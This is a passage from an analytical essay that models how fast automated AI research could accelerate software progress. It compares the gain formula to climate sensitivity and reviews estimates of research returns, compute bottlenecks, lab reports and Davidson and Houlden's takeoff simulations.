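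The date of infinity also depends on the growth equation being a power law. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date. Suppose S is the number of AI researchers, and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of S, perhaps because they benefit slightly from one another's work. The rate of improvement is then proportional to S × log(S). The percentage growth rate rises exponentially, but S remains finite at every date. Ord considers this form plausible, though extra duplication of effort or a growing scarcity of ideas could easily stop it from holding.

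Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence for the gain formula. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This is faster than exponential growth, but the measure would never become infinite. Under the gain formula, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls in a straight line. Growth rates of 10% and then 20% have reciprocals of 10 and 5, so the next reciprocal would be 0 and the growth rate would be infinite by the third month. Distinguishing these patterns requires several accurate measurements of the growth rate, preferably close to the supposed blow-up date, when it may be too late to do much about the result.

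### The wait until blow-up

Blow-up occurs when (m − 1)gt reaches 1, so the wait is 1/((m − 1)g). Since m − 1 equals p(1 − 1/r), this can also be written as

wait = (1/pg)/(1 − 1/r)

This is another gain formula, with 1/r in place of f. Stronger returns to research raise r and so lower 1/r. As r falls towards 1 from above, 1/r rises towards its critical value of 1, so a large "gain" here means a long wait.

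With the same central assumptions, the first factor, 1/pg, is roughly 2 months. If r is 2, the second factor is 2 and blow-up comes after about 4 months. If r is 1.2, the second factor is 6 and blow-up comes after about 11 months. If r is 1.02, the second factor is 51 and blow-up comes after nearly 8 years.

When r is drawn from Davidson and Houlden's range, it is below 1 in 42% of cases, and blow-up never comes. The chance of a finite wait longer than one year is 7.5%, falling to 3.6% for two years, 1.7% for four and 0.9% for eight. This is a power law with an index close to 1, so the average wait is infinite even among the cases that do blow up. Short waits have no such tail, since the highest r in the range, 3.6, gives a wait of 2.7 months, and even an infinite r gives 2.0 months. The same uncertainty about r therefore produces a fat tail of very fast growth on a fixed date, but a fat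 tail of very long waits for the date of blow-up.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a slower blow-up. Automating software research alone puts its model exactly at the critical value, where the wait for a blow-up is infinite. In a simulation that adds just 5% automation in other sectors, the model reaches infinity within six years. The model has more loops than the single equation used here, but in both, a small step past the critical value causes a blow-up, though not immediately.

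Even if the model takes a long time to reach infinity, very large improvements could come sooner. The table compares the blow-up date with the time needed for 20 doublings, which would make software about a million times as good.

| Returns to research (r) | Time to a millionfold improvement | Time to blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | Never |
| 1 | 7.5 months | Never |
| 1.02 | 7.2 months | 7.7 years |
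| 1.2 | 5.5 months | 11 months |
| 2 | 3.3 months | 3.8 months |

The time to a millionfold improvement doesn't jump at r = 1, because 20 doublings take a finite time whether each is slightly shorter or slightly longer than the last. On this calculation, r = 0.98 and r = 1.02 give nearly the same time. The division by zero, and the fat tail of long waits it produces, come from calculating when software becomes infinitely good. For planning, the time to a specified large improvement is more useful. Very low values of r still cause long delays, with 20 doublings taking about 44 years at r = 0.4, the bottom of the range.

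### The level reached by a given date

Because the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − 1), when it rises by some factor, the software level S rises by that factor raised to the power 1/(m − 1). For r = 1.2, m is 1.05 and the power is 20. With no ceiling, the growth rate after six months is only 2.2 times its initial value, but software is about 7 million times as good. It would be about 66,000 times as good if growth had stayed at its initial rate.

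Raising the gain to such a high power makes the tail far fatter than the climate's. With r again drawn from the same range, there is an 11.5% chance that the equation has already reached infinity three months after full automation. Excluding those cases, the chances of very large improvements are as follows.

| Improvement in software after 3 months | Doublings | Chance of exceeding it without having reached blow-up |
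|---|---|---|
| About a millionfold | 20 | 7.2% |
| About a billionfold | 30 | 1.7% |
| About a trillionfold | 40 | 0.4% |

When the threshold rises a thousandfold, the chance of exceeding it falls by a factor of only about 4. This is a power law with a tail index of about 0.2. With the climate model's index of 1, the chance would fall by a factor of a thousand.

Every ten extra doublings also divide the chance by about 4, so the chance falls exponentially with the number of doublings. An exponential falls faster than any power law, so the average number of doublings is finite. The average level is infinite even without the blow-up cases, although both columns describe the same software on the same date.

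The tail index of the level is 1/(gt), so it depends on the date as well as on the measure. It falls to about 0.05 by twelve months. This model therefore has no single tail index for "how good AI will be", whereas Roe and Baker's tail index is 1 whatever the mean and spread of the feedbacks.

### How the choice of measure changes the tail

It is unclear whether progress is more naturally measured in levels or in doublings, and the climate formula has a similar ambiguity. Roe and Baker's bell curve for f implies a bell curve for 1/T, the reciprocal of the warming. If scientists reported how much extra heat the planet sheds per degree of warming, their estimate would be about 1.2 watts per square metre, with a standard deviation of 0.4 and no fat tail. But climate researchers have a good reason to care about degrees, since ice sheets and crops respond to temperature, not its reciprocal.

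AI has no equally obvious unit. Ord illustrates this with chess. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate, so some papers describe their progress as linear, but in the underlying measure it is exponential. The growth exponent m is 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the underlying scale, so the same programs can appear far below the critical value or exactly at it.

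Some changes of scale affect the results much less. Suppose one laboratory measures software by S and another by S². The second laboratory sees growth rates twice as high, but its m − 1 is half as large, so the product (m − 1)g is the same for both. The two laboratories therefore agree about the blow-up date and about how much growth has sped up since full automation. However, the tail index of the level is half as large for S² as for S.

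Ord finds more generally that if two measures always grow without limit together, and one reaches infinity on a certain date, the other must reach infinity on the same date. This applies to a quantity and its logarithm, so taking logarithms can hide an acceleration but can't remove a blow-up. The blow-up date therefore depends less on the choice of measure than the shape of the growth curve or the fatness of the tail does.

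When two measures are not similar, one can go to infinity while the other stays finite. In one of Ord's examples, the average time a system works before making a mistake goes to infinity when its reliability reaches 100%. Reliability has no upper tail, because it cannot exceed 100%. Ord sees some resemblance between this average and the time horizon published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in METR's test, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

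Most of these calculations measure the efficiency of AI software, counting improvements as extra copies of an AI researcher. Ord says a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. Such a model may give a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But even unlimited efficiency might leave some problems unsolved. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord suggests performance could level off on other tasks.

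Tadepalli objects to the measure for another reason. If research effort is a single number, then a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students must do better AI research than one of the field's leading scientists, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Tadepalli instead tracks efficiency (how much work AI gets from each unit of computing power on tasks it can do) and capability (the share of tasks it can do at all). Each has its own returns to research, and the lower of the two returns determines whether growth accelerates in the long run. An error in estimating the higher return therefore hardly matters unless it is large enough to change which return is lower.

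The objection about measurement is serious for any statement about average levels of AI, because an average can be infinite when measured in levels but finite when measured in doublings, and the model gives no reason to prefer either measure. The objection matters less for the probability of passing the critical value, which stays the same if we switch to a similar measure, as long as passing that value means reaching infinity.

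### How much probability lies beyond the critical value

In practice, climate sensitivity and AI takeoff differ most in how likely f is to be 1 or above. In Roe and Baker's 2007 climate example, that probability is about 0.4%. With the bell curve that matches the ranges in the 2020 climate assessment, it is only about one in a million.

The critical value of r for AI's growth rate depends on the date at which the growth rate is measured. One year after full automation, f has reached 1 if r is above about 1.18. The table uses Davidson and Houlden's range for r, keeps their other inputs at their central values, and leaves out the ceiling.

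| Time since full automation | r at which f has reached 1 | Chance that r is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.79 | 12% |
| 6 months | 1.45 | 41% |
| 1 year | 1.18 | 51% |
| 2 years | 1.08 | 55% |
| No time limit | 1 | 58% |

About half the probability therefore lies beyond the critical value at one year, more than a hundred times the share in the 2007 climate example. The result depends on how much full automation initially speeds up research, for which Davidson and Houlden give a range of 2 to 32 times. The chance of blow-up within a year is 12% at the bottom of that range, still about thirty times the climate share, and 57% at the top.

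Tadepalli reached a similar result with the two-part model. The central estimates of the returns are 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). When all the inputs were drawn at random from their uncertainty distributions, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. This figure has no time limit, so it should be compared with the 58% in the last row of the table. The two numbers are close, but Tadepalli's model assumes that a shortage of computing power for experiments never slows research, which makes acceleration easier, while Davidson and Houlden's assumes that AI can already do every research task.

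The tail of finite growth rates matters little because so much of the probability lies beyond the critical value. One year after full automation, the chance that growth is still finite but more than 10 times as fast as at the start is 0.8%, and the chance that it is still finite but more than 20 times as fast is 0.4%. These chances follow the same power law as those in the climate model, but both are less than a fiftieth of the probability that the critical value has been passed.

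Climate scientists cut off their distribution at the critical value. Doing the same to the AI distribution would discard about half of it, including every case in which the equation predicts the fastest growth, and no historical record justifies that cut. The gain formula has no finite answer for the discarded cases. How fast AI improves in them depends on the ceiling on software and on how quickly each generation of AI can build the next, and the formula includes neither.

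## How close to the critical value is AI research?

About half the AI cases lie beyond the critical value because Davidson and Houlden's range for r, the returns to research, runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Analysts base such estimates on how productive human research has been, then adjust them for a future in which AI does the research and the supply of chips stays fixed.

### Two growth rates that are hard to measure

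When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Most studies measure software by its algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1.

They also list other estimates they could have used. Efficiency has grown by a factor of 1.5 to 10 a year, depending on model size and which improvements count. Staff at the leading AI companies has grown by a factor of 2 to 3 a year. The table shows the r each combination implies.

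| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Disagreement about two growth rates is therefore enough to produce almost the whole range from 0.4 to 3.6, even if the formula is right.

Research effort is hard to measure because it combines people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for the AI systems that assist researchers. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of spending, assuming that companies spend on each until an extra dollar buys the same progress from any of them. But no public data show how much laboratories spend on running AI for their own research, and that amount is changing quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing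 power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Headcounts are also imprecise because they include many people who do no research.

Algorithmic efficiency has a different problem because nobody observes it directly. Analysts usually calculate it as the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. This works badly if new algorithms help mainly when training uses more compute. Tadepalli cites an experiment in which researchers retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. The remaining changes contributed a factor of only 2.6, or about 9% a year.

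If only that part continued once the supply of chips stopped growing, r would be about 0.1. This is surely too low, because today's computers are large enough for scale-dependent improvements to work, and researchers have probably not found them all. Still, it shows that much of the historical progress may have depended on hardware growth, which the software-only scenario rules out.

### Estimates from chess, vision and language

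The best data come from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, estimates r for Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers measure how much each change improves its play, and the paper converts those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measures research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error follows a bell curve, the chance that r exceeds 1 is about 13%.

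Epoch AI had much less data for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), linear programming and programs that solve logic puzzles. For each, it had a single average growth rate in efficiency, and it measured effort by counting the people who published relevant papers. The median r was above 1 in all four, but none of the results was statistically significant. Epoch AI gives most weight to the chess result because its data are the best, though chess is also the domain least like modern AI research. For the American economy as a whole, r is only about 0.25 to 0.32, so the returns to software research are unusually high by any of these estimates.

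Tadepalli lists Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates from 2025 as 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09, and 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. The whole range for language models is above the critical value, but Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields and much of the work inside companies. They also doubted that a formula designed for economies growing by a few percent a year would hold if the number of researchers suddenly grew a thousandfold. They concluded that experiments would be more useful than further analysis of the same records.

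### How Davidson and Houlden arrived at 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments. For each one, the last column of the table shows what the final estimate would have been if they had left out only that adjustment.

| Adjustment | Multiply r by | r afterwards | Final r without it |
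|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 1.45 | 4 | 0.8 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 0.75 | 3 | 1.6 |
| No larger computers to develop algorithms for | 9/16 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Ideas become harder to find before full automation | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The first adjustment is the largest. A laboratory that can train a model with half the computing power can also use the full amount to train a better model. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings in the number of AI researchers that improvement in the model is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden choose 2, although they say they trust the experiments more.

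The second covers techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. These make AI more useful without changing the main training run, but their returns may diminish quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Davidson and Houlden give no calculation for the factor of 1.45.

Davidson and Houlden next account for the fixed supply of chips in this scenario, which means researchers can no longer run more experiments every year as they did in the past. But the most informative experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, and laboratories have never been able to run many experiments of that size, because the largest runs grew as fast as the supply of chips. Davidson and Houlden therefore reduce r only from 4 to 3.

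The fourth adjustment is for improvements that depend on scale. Each new generation of hardware may have let researchers find easy improvements that nobody had looked for at that scale. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for image recognition halved every 9 months. OpenAI found a halving time of 16 months when it held performance fixed, which excludes much of this effect. Multiplying Epoch's rate of progress by 9/16 gives OpenAI's rate.

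Finally, research will become harder between now and full automation. They assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude below its ceiling and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. On that assumption, an improvement of three orders of magnitude by 2030 would reduce r by 30%.

Only the starting point and the fourth adjustment are based on measured rates of progress. Together they give 1.4 × 9/16, or about 0.8, which is close to the chess estimate and below the critical value. The remaining adjustments, which are based mostly on judgement, multiply this by 1.5, which raises it above 1. The final r also depends heavily on the choice of 2 in the first adjustment. Using the figure from machine-learning experiments instead would have given a final r of 1.0, and using the one from productivity studies would have given 1.5.

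Davidson and Houlden also chose the range by judgement, dividing and multiplying 1.2 by 3, and they acknowledge that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence their results. The width of the range has little effect on the chance that r exceeds 1, which is 58% with their factor of 3, 63% with a factor of 2 and 56% with a factor of 5. The middle of the range matters more. Replacing 1.2 with the chess estimate of 0.83, while keeping the factor of 3, lowers the chance to 42%.

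### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The reduction from 4 to 3 is the most disputed step, because it depends on how well extra thinking can make up for scarce chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution (σ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company will use about σ% more computing power per worker. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and careful thought can replace a large share of the experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra thinking soon adds little without more computing power.

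*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the critical value depends on σ. The formula r = λα/β, with a constant weight α for labour, holds only when σ is exactly 1. As the number of AI researchers grows, labour's weight rises towards 1 if σ is above 1, raising r, and falls towards zero if σ is below 1. When σ is below 1, growth could accelerate without limit only if past discoveries made further percentage improvements easier to find, in which case human researchers could have started an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

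The table uses Davidson and Houlden's central values for λ and β and gives labour and computing power equal weight at the start.

| AI labour compared with the start | r if σ = 0.5 | r if σ = 1 | r if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 0.02 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

If σ is 0.5, even unlimited AI labour could only double the research input, and r would fall below 1 once labour had grown by about 40%. A modest difference in σ therefore matters more than most disagreements over growth rates.

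To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this implies a σ of 2.58, which would make computing power and researchers strong substitutes.

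Their second calculation uses the same history but measures computing power by how many experiments it could run, each about as large as the biggest training run of the time. As models grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, but spending still shifted from staff towards computing power. This suggests that researchers could not do without the experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

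The data cannot show which unit is right. The first calculation fits a laboratory that learns most of what it needs from small experiments, and the second fits one that must test every idea at full size. More efficient algorithms do not remove the bottleneck in the second case, because they improve the leading models as much as the experiments. But AI systems doing research might escape it by becoming better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

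The second estimate also lacks data on research computing power over time, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training computing power. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same every year, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Even the ratio for a single year is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would not harm the estimate, but nobody has shown that the ratio stayed constant for a decade.

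Even the middle case, with σ at 1, could bring most estimates below the critical value. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour's weight in research is also a third, and experiments grew as fast as everything else in the past, then fixing the supply of chips divides r by 3. Ho and Whitfill's estimates would fall from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for vision. If the number of useful experiments never grew, the historical figures already include the bottleneck and need no reduction. Davidson and Houlden's cut of a quarter is a compromise between these positions. If they had halved r at that step, in line with the weight of 0.5 they use elsewhere, their final estimate would have been 0.8.

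### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing the actual gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 9%, with the required gain, 15%.

They derive the threshold by tracing the feedback loop once. With r at 1, doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency. Past gains from training compute suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself without more chips or staff, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise it by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet the threshold.

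The estimate of the actual figure starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model available then, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. That works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points.

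Every input to the feedback factor of 0.6 is uncertain. The next table varies two of them, the engineers' speed-up and the r used to calculate the threshold. Technical workers reported a speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times in a separate METR survey, and the three values of r correspond to efficiency growing by a factor of 2.5, 3 and 10 a year.

| Speed-up from AI since early 2025 | f if r = 0.8 | f if r = 1 | f if r = 2.1 |
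|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1.4 times | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Most of these values are well below 1, and there are good reasons to prefer the lower rows. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. That figure also applies to engineers' own work, while research also depends on experiments. If labour has a weight of a third, a fourfold increase in its productivity gives an f of only about 0.2.

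f could also be higher, because 9% is an average over 16 points. If the benefit of each point had risen linearly from zero, the latest point would be worth about 17%, which would put f at 1.1. With a twofold speed-up, the latest point would be worth 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit is probably rising, since recent improvements in AI have helped researchers far more than early ones did. They cite tests by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

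### Separating efficiency from capability

Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for the efficiency return is again a ratio of growth rates, in this case efficiency to research staff. The main evidence for efficiency growth is the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, Tadepalli estimates that efficiency improved 3.2-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. Pooling this with three estimates based on training lowers the estimate to 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so r is barely above 1.

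Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. How much research each doubling automates depends on how work is divided between short and long tasks. The human completion times of 96 tasks in METR's test suite follow a power law with a tail index of 1.31. If research follows the same pattern, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that AI could not do before. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to computing power, and calculates a capability return of 3.45.

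That figure is uncertain because real research may contain more very long tasks than METR's suite. The capability return drops to about 1.4 with the lowest tail index that Tadepalli considers, 0.52, or if different research tasks can't substitute for one another at all. With both assumptions, it drops to 0.5.

Efficiency is the lower return in 80% of Tadepalli's simulated cases, and its growth rate affects whether growth accelerates far more than any other input does. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Growth accelerates in none of the fifth of cases where efficiency grows slowest and in 85% of the fifth where efficiency grows fastest. It accelerates in 49% of all cases, but that share depends on the input ranges, which Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli declines to call it a probability.

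### What the laboratories report

In late 2026, some AI companies published direct observations of their own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that its research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. If each agent-workday were worth a human day, OpenAI would have about four times as much research labour as its staff alone. With Davidson and Houlden's central value for p, progress would then be only about 1.5 times as fast. Agents also still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because the work that is hardest to automate would become the bottleneck.

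OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. By October, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

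These figures show that AI is taking over more tasks, so its weight in research is probably growing. They are not estimates of r, which depends on how much the extra work improves the next model. The 46% figure also doesn't mean that AI does 46% of the research, because people will tend to hand over the tasks that agents do well.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant speed-up in AI progress, even though AI was writing most of the company's production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The new model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

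Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models. Google launched four of them between October 13 and November 18. The two accounts are compatible if AI's contribution kept the trend from slowing as research got harder. But four versions of one generation in five weeks are poor evidence of faster progress, and the October finding rests on a measured trend.

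A steady trend is compatible with an f close to zero, but also with an f of 0.6, because the gain takes years to build up and much of AI's help is recent. It is evidence against the highest values in the earlier table, though an f that passed 1 only in the last few months might not show up yet. If effort is now growing much faster than before while capabilities improve at the old rate, dividing the growth rate of capabilities by that of effort will give a lower r. That result would also be hard to interpret, because the method assumes steady growth and some of the new effort has not yet had time to affect capabilities.

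### Why the climate evidence is stronger

In the 2020 climate assessment, the 90% range for f is 0.48 to 0.74. The range for AI is much wider. If AI labour had half the weight in research, Davidson and Houlden's range for r would imply an f between 0.2 and 1.8.

Part of the difference is that climate scientists can use physics to work out each feedback separately. There is no comparable theory of how many good ideas about AI remain or how much thinking each will take, so analysts have to extrapolate from past rates of discovery.

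Climate scientists can also combine kinds of evidence, such as volcanic eruptions and the ice ages, that mostly go wrong for different reasons. The AI estimates share much more of their evidence. Davidson and Houlden's starting point, one of Ho and Whitfill's estimates and one of the four in Tadepalli's pool all come from computer vision, and several studies use the same staff counts from a few companies. The five estimates of r near 1 are therefore not independent, and multiplying their probabilities, as Annan and Hargreaves did for climate sensitivity, would produce a range that is much too narrow.

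The most important difference between climate and AI research is that the ice age rules out an f close to 1 for the planet, whatever climate models predict. AI research has not run away so far, but this is weak evidence about r. While people do most of the work, the overall loop could be weak with an r of either 0.5 or 3, and the difference will appear only as AI does more of the work. By then, α may also have changed, because thinking will be plentiful and chips scarce.

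Laboratories could test some of this in advance by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. This would show directly how well labour and computing power can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues say this would be expensive. They suggest using AI labour in place of some of the human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The most useful data for estimating r would be the computing power used to train models since 2024 and the amount laboratories spend on running AI for their own research. Laboratories don't routinely publish either figure.

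## What do takeoff simulations show at the fast end?

For about half the plausible values of r, the uncapped growth equation reaches infinity within a year of full automation. A simulation can give those cases a finite answer by including a ceiling on how efficient AI software can become. Davidson and Houlden published such a simulation in August 2025. It starts when AI takes over all AI research, and it keeps the supply of chips fixed from then on.

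### How the simulation works

The program advances one software doubling at a time and repeats four steps:

1. Double the level of software.
2. Add the time this doubling took to the total.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)) to get the length of the next doubling.
4. Subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

The fourth step guarantees that r eventually falls below 1. From then on, each doubling takes longer than the last, so no run can reach infinity.

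For each run, the program draws four inputs at random.

| Input | Range | Middle value | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 | Log-uniform |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Log-uniform |
| Effect of parallel labour (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Log-uniform |
| Distance to the ceiling | 6 to 16 years of progress | 11 | Uniform |

The estimate of the initial speed-up is based mainly on opinion. Five AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be with 30 AIs per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Their answers imply that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the total came to 28. Other methods gave 15 and 21. Davidson and Houlden chose a central estimate of 8 to be conservative, partly because weaker AI systems will already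 have made some of the easy improvements.

The last input is measured in "years of progress", each equal to what AI as a whole recently achieved in a year from better software and more computing power together. Software has been doubling every three months, by their estimate, and accounts for half of all progress, so a year of progress equals eight software doublings. Three years of progress separate GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT.

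### A run with the middle values

With every input at its middle value, the ceiling is 88 doublings away and the first doubling takes 11 days. The four steps give this run.

| Doublings completed | Years of progress | Time since full automation | Current r | Length of next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days |
| 15 | 1.9 | 4.7 months | 1.00 | 9 days |
| 24 | 3.0 | 7.3 months | 0.87 | 10 days |
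| 35 | 4.4 | 11.7 months | 0.72 | 17 days |
| 49 | 6.1 | 2.4 years | 0.53 | 94 days |

Without a ceiling, software reaches infinity in about 11 months with the same inputs. With the ceiling, the pace of progress peaks after less than five months, at only 1.3 times its initial value. By the end of the first year, software has doubled about 35 times. It would have doubled 32 times at a constant initial pace, so in this run the feedback adds very little to the progress from the initial jump. After two and a half years, software improves more slowly than it did before automation, even though it is only a little over halfway to the ceiling.

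Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter. The figures are years of progress in the first year after full automation.

| Input varied | Bottom of its range | Middle | Top of its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | 1.0 | 4.4 | 11 |
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Distance to the ceiling | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Effect of parallel labour | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The ceiling seems to matter little in this table only because its row holds r at the middle value. At the top of r's range, software reaches the ceiling within the year, and the distance to the ceiling alone determines the result. Even an r of 2.4 gives 10.3 of the 11 available years. The runs that would reach infinity soonest without a ceiling therefore end up near the ceiling, wherever it is set.

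### Results and two variants

The table shows the share of runs that made at least the stated amount of progress. The last row, included for comparison, leaves out both the feedback and the ceiling, so progress jumps to its new speed and stays there.

| Version | 3 years in one year | 10 years in one year | 3 years in four months | 10 years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
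| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With a gradual boost | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |
| Initial speed-up alone | 60% | 17% | 21% | 0% |

Over a full year, the initial speed-up alone gives almost the same results as the main simulation. Feedback makes some runs faster, but the ceiling and low values of r make others slower, and these effects nearly cancel at these two thresholds. The effects do not cancel over four months. Ten years of progress in four months would need a constant speed-up of 60 times, well above the maximum of 32, so all of that 12% comes from runs in which feedback accelerates progress.

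The retraining variant allows for the time needed to train each new model. When software progress becomes twice as fast, training must take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after every five software doublings, it now doubles after every six. Fast runs became slightly more common, although this change should have made them rarer. This is probably because the same rule also makes slowdowns gentler, which helps a run nearing its ceiling.

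In the gradual-boost variant, AI adds 10% to the pace of research at first, and its contribution grows over five years to the level drawn for that run. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from about 17% to 32% because Davidson and Houlden also changed the inputs. This variant begins earlier, when software is less advanced, so they raised the middle value of r to 1.7 and moved the ceiling three years further away. Davidson later said that with the original inputs, a gradual start makes takeoff slower. The changes to r and the ceiling were well within the uncertainty about both, yet they almost doubled the chance of the fastest outcomes.

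### Is the tail a power law?

In the simulations, the probability of at least three years of progress in one year is 57%, and the probability of at least ten years is 18%. If the probability followed a power law between these points, the tail index would be 0.96. For progress in four months, the index would be 1.02. Both are, by coincidence, very close to the index of 1 that Roe and Baker's bell curve for feedbacks gives for climate sensitivity.

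A power law can fit any two points on a falling curve, but so can many other curves. An exponential fits the one-year results equally well, and the initial speed-up alone comes close, but the three give different predictions further out.

| Curve | More than 10 years | More than 15 years | More than 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 18% | 12% | 6% |
| Exponential | 18% | 8% | 0.7% |
| Initial speed-up alone | 17% | 2% | 0% |

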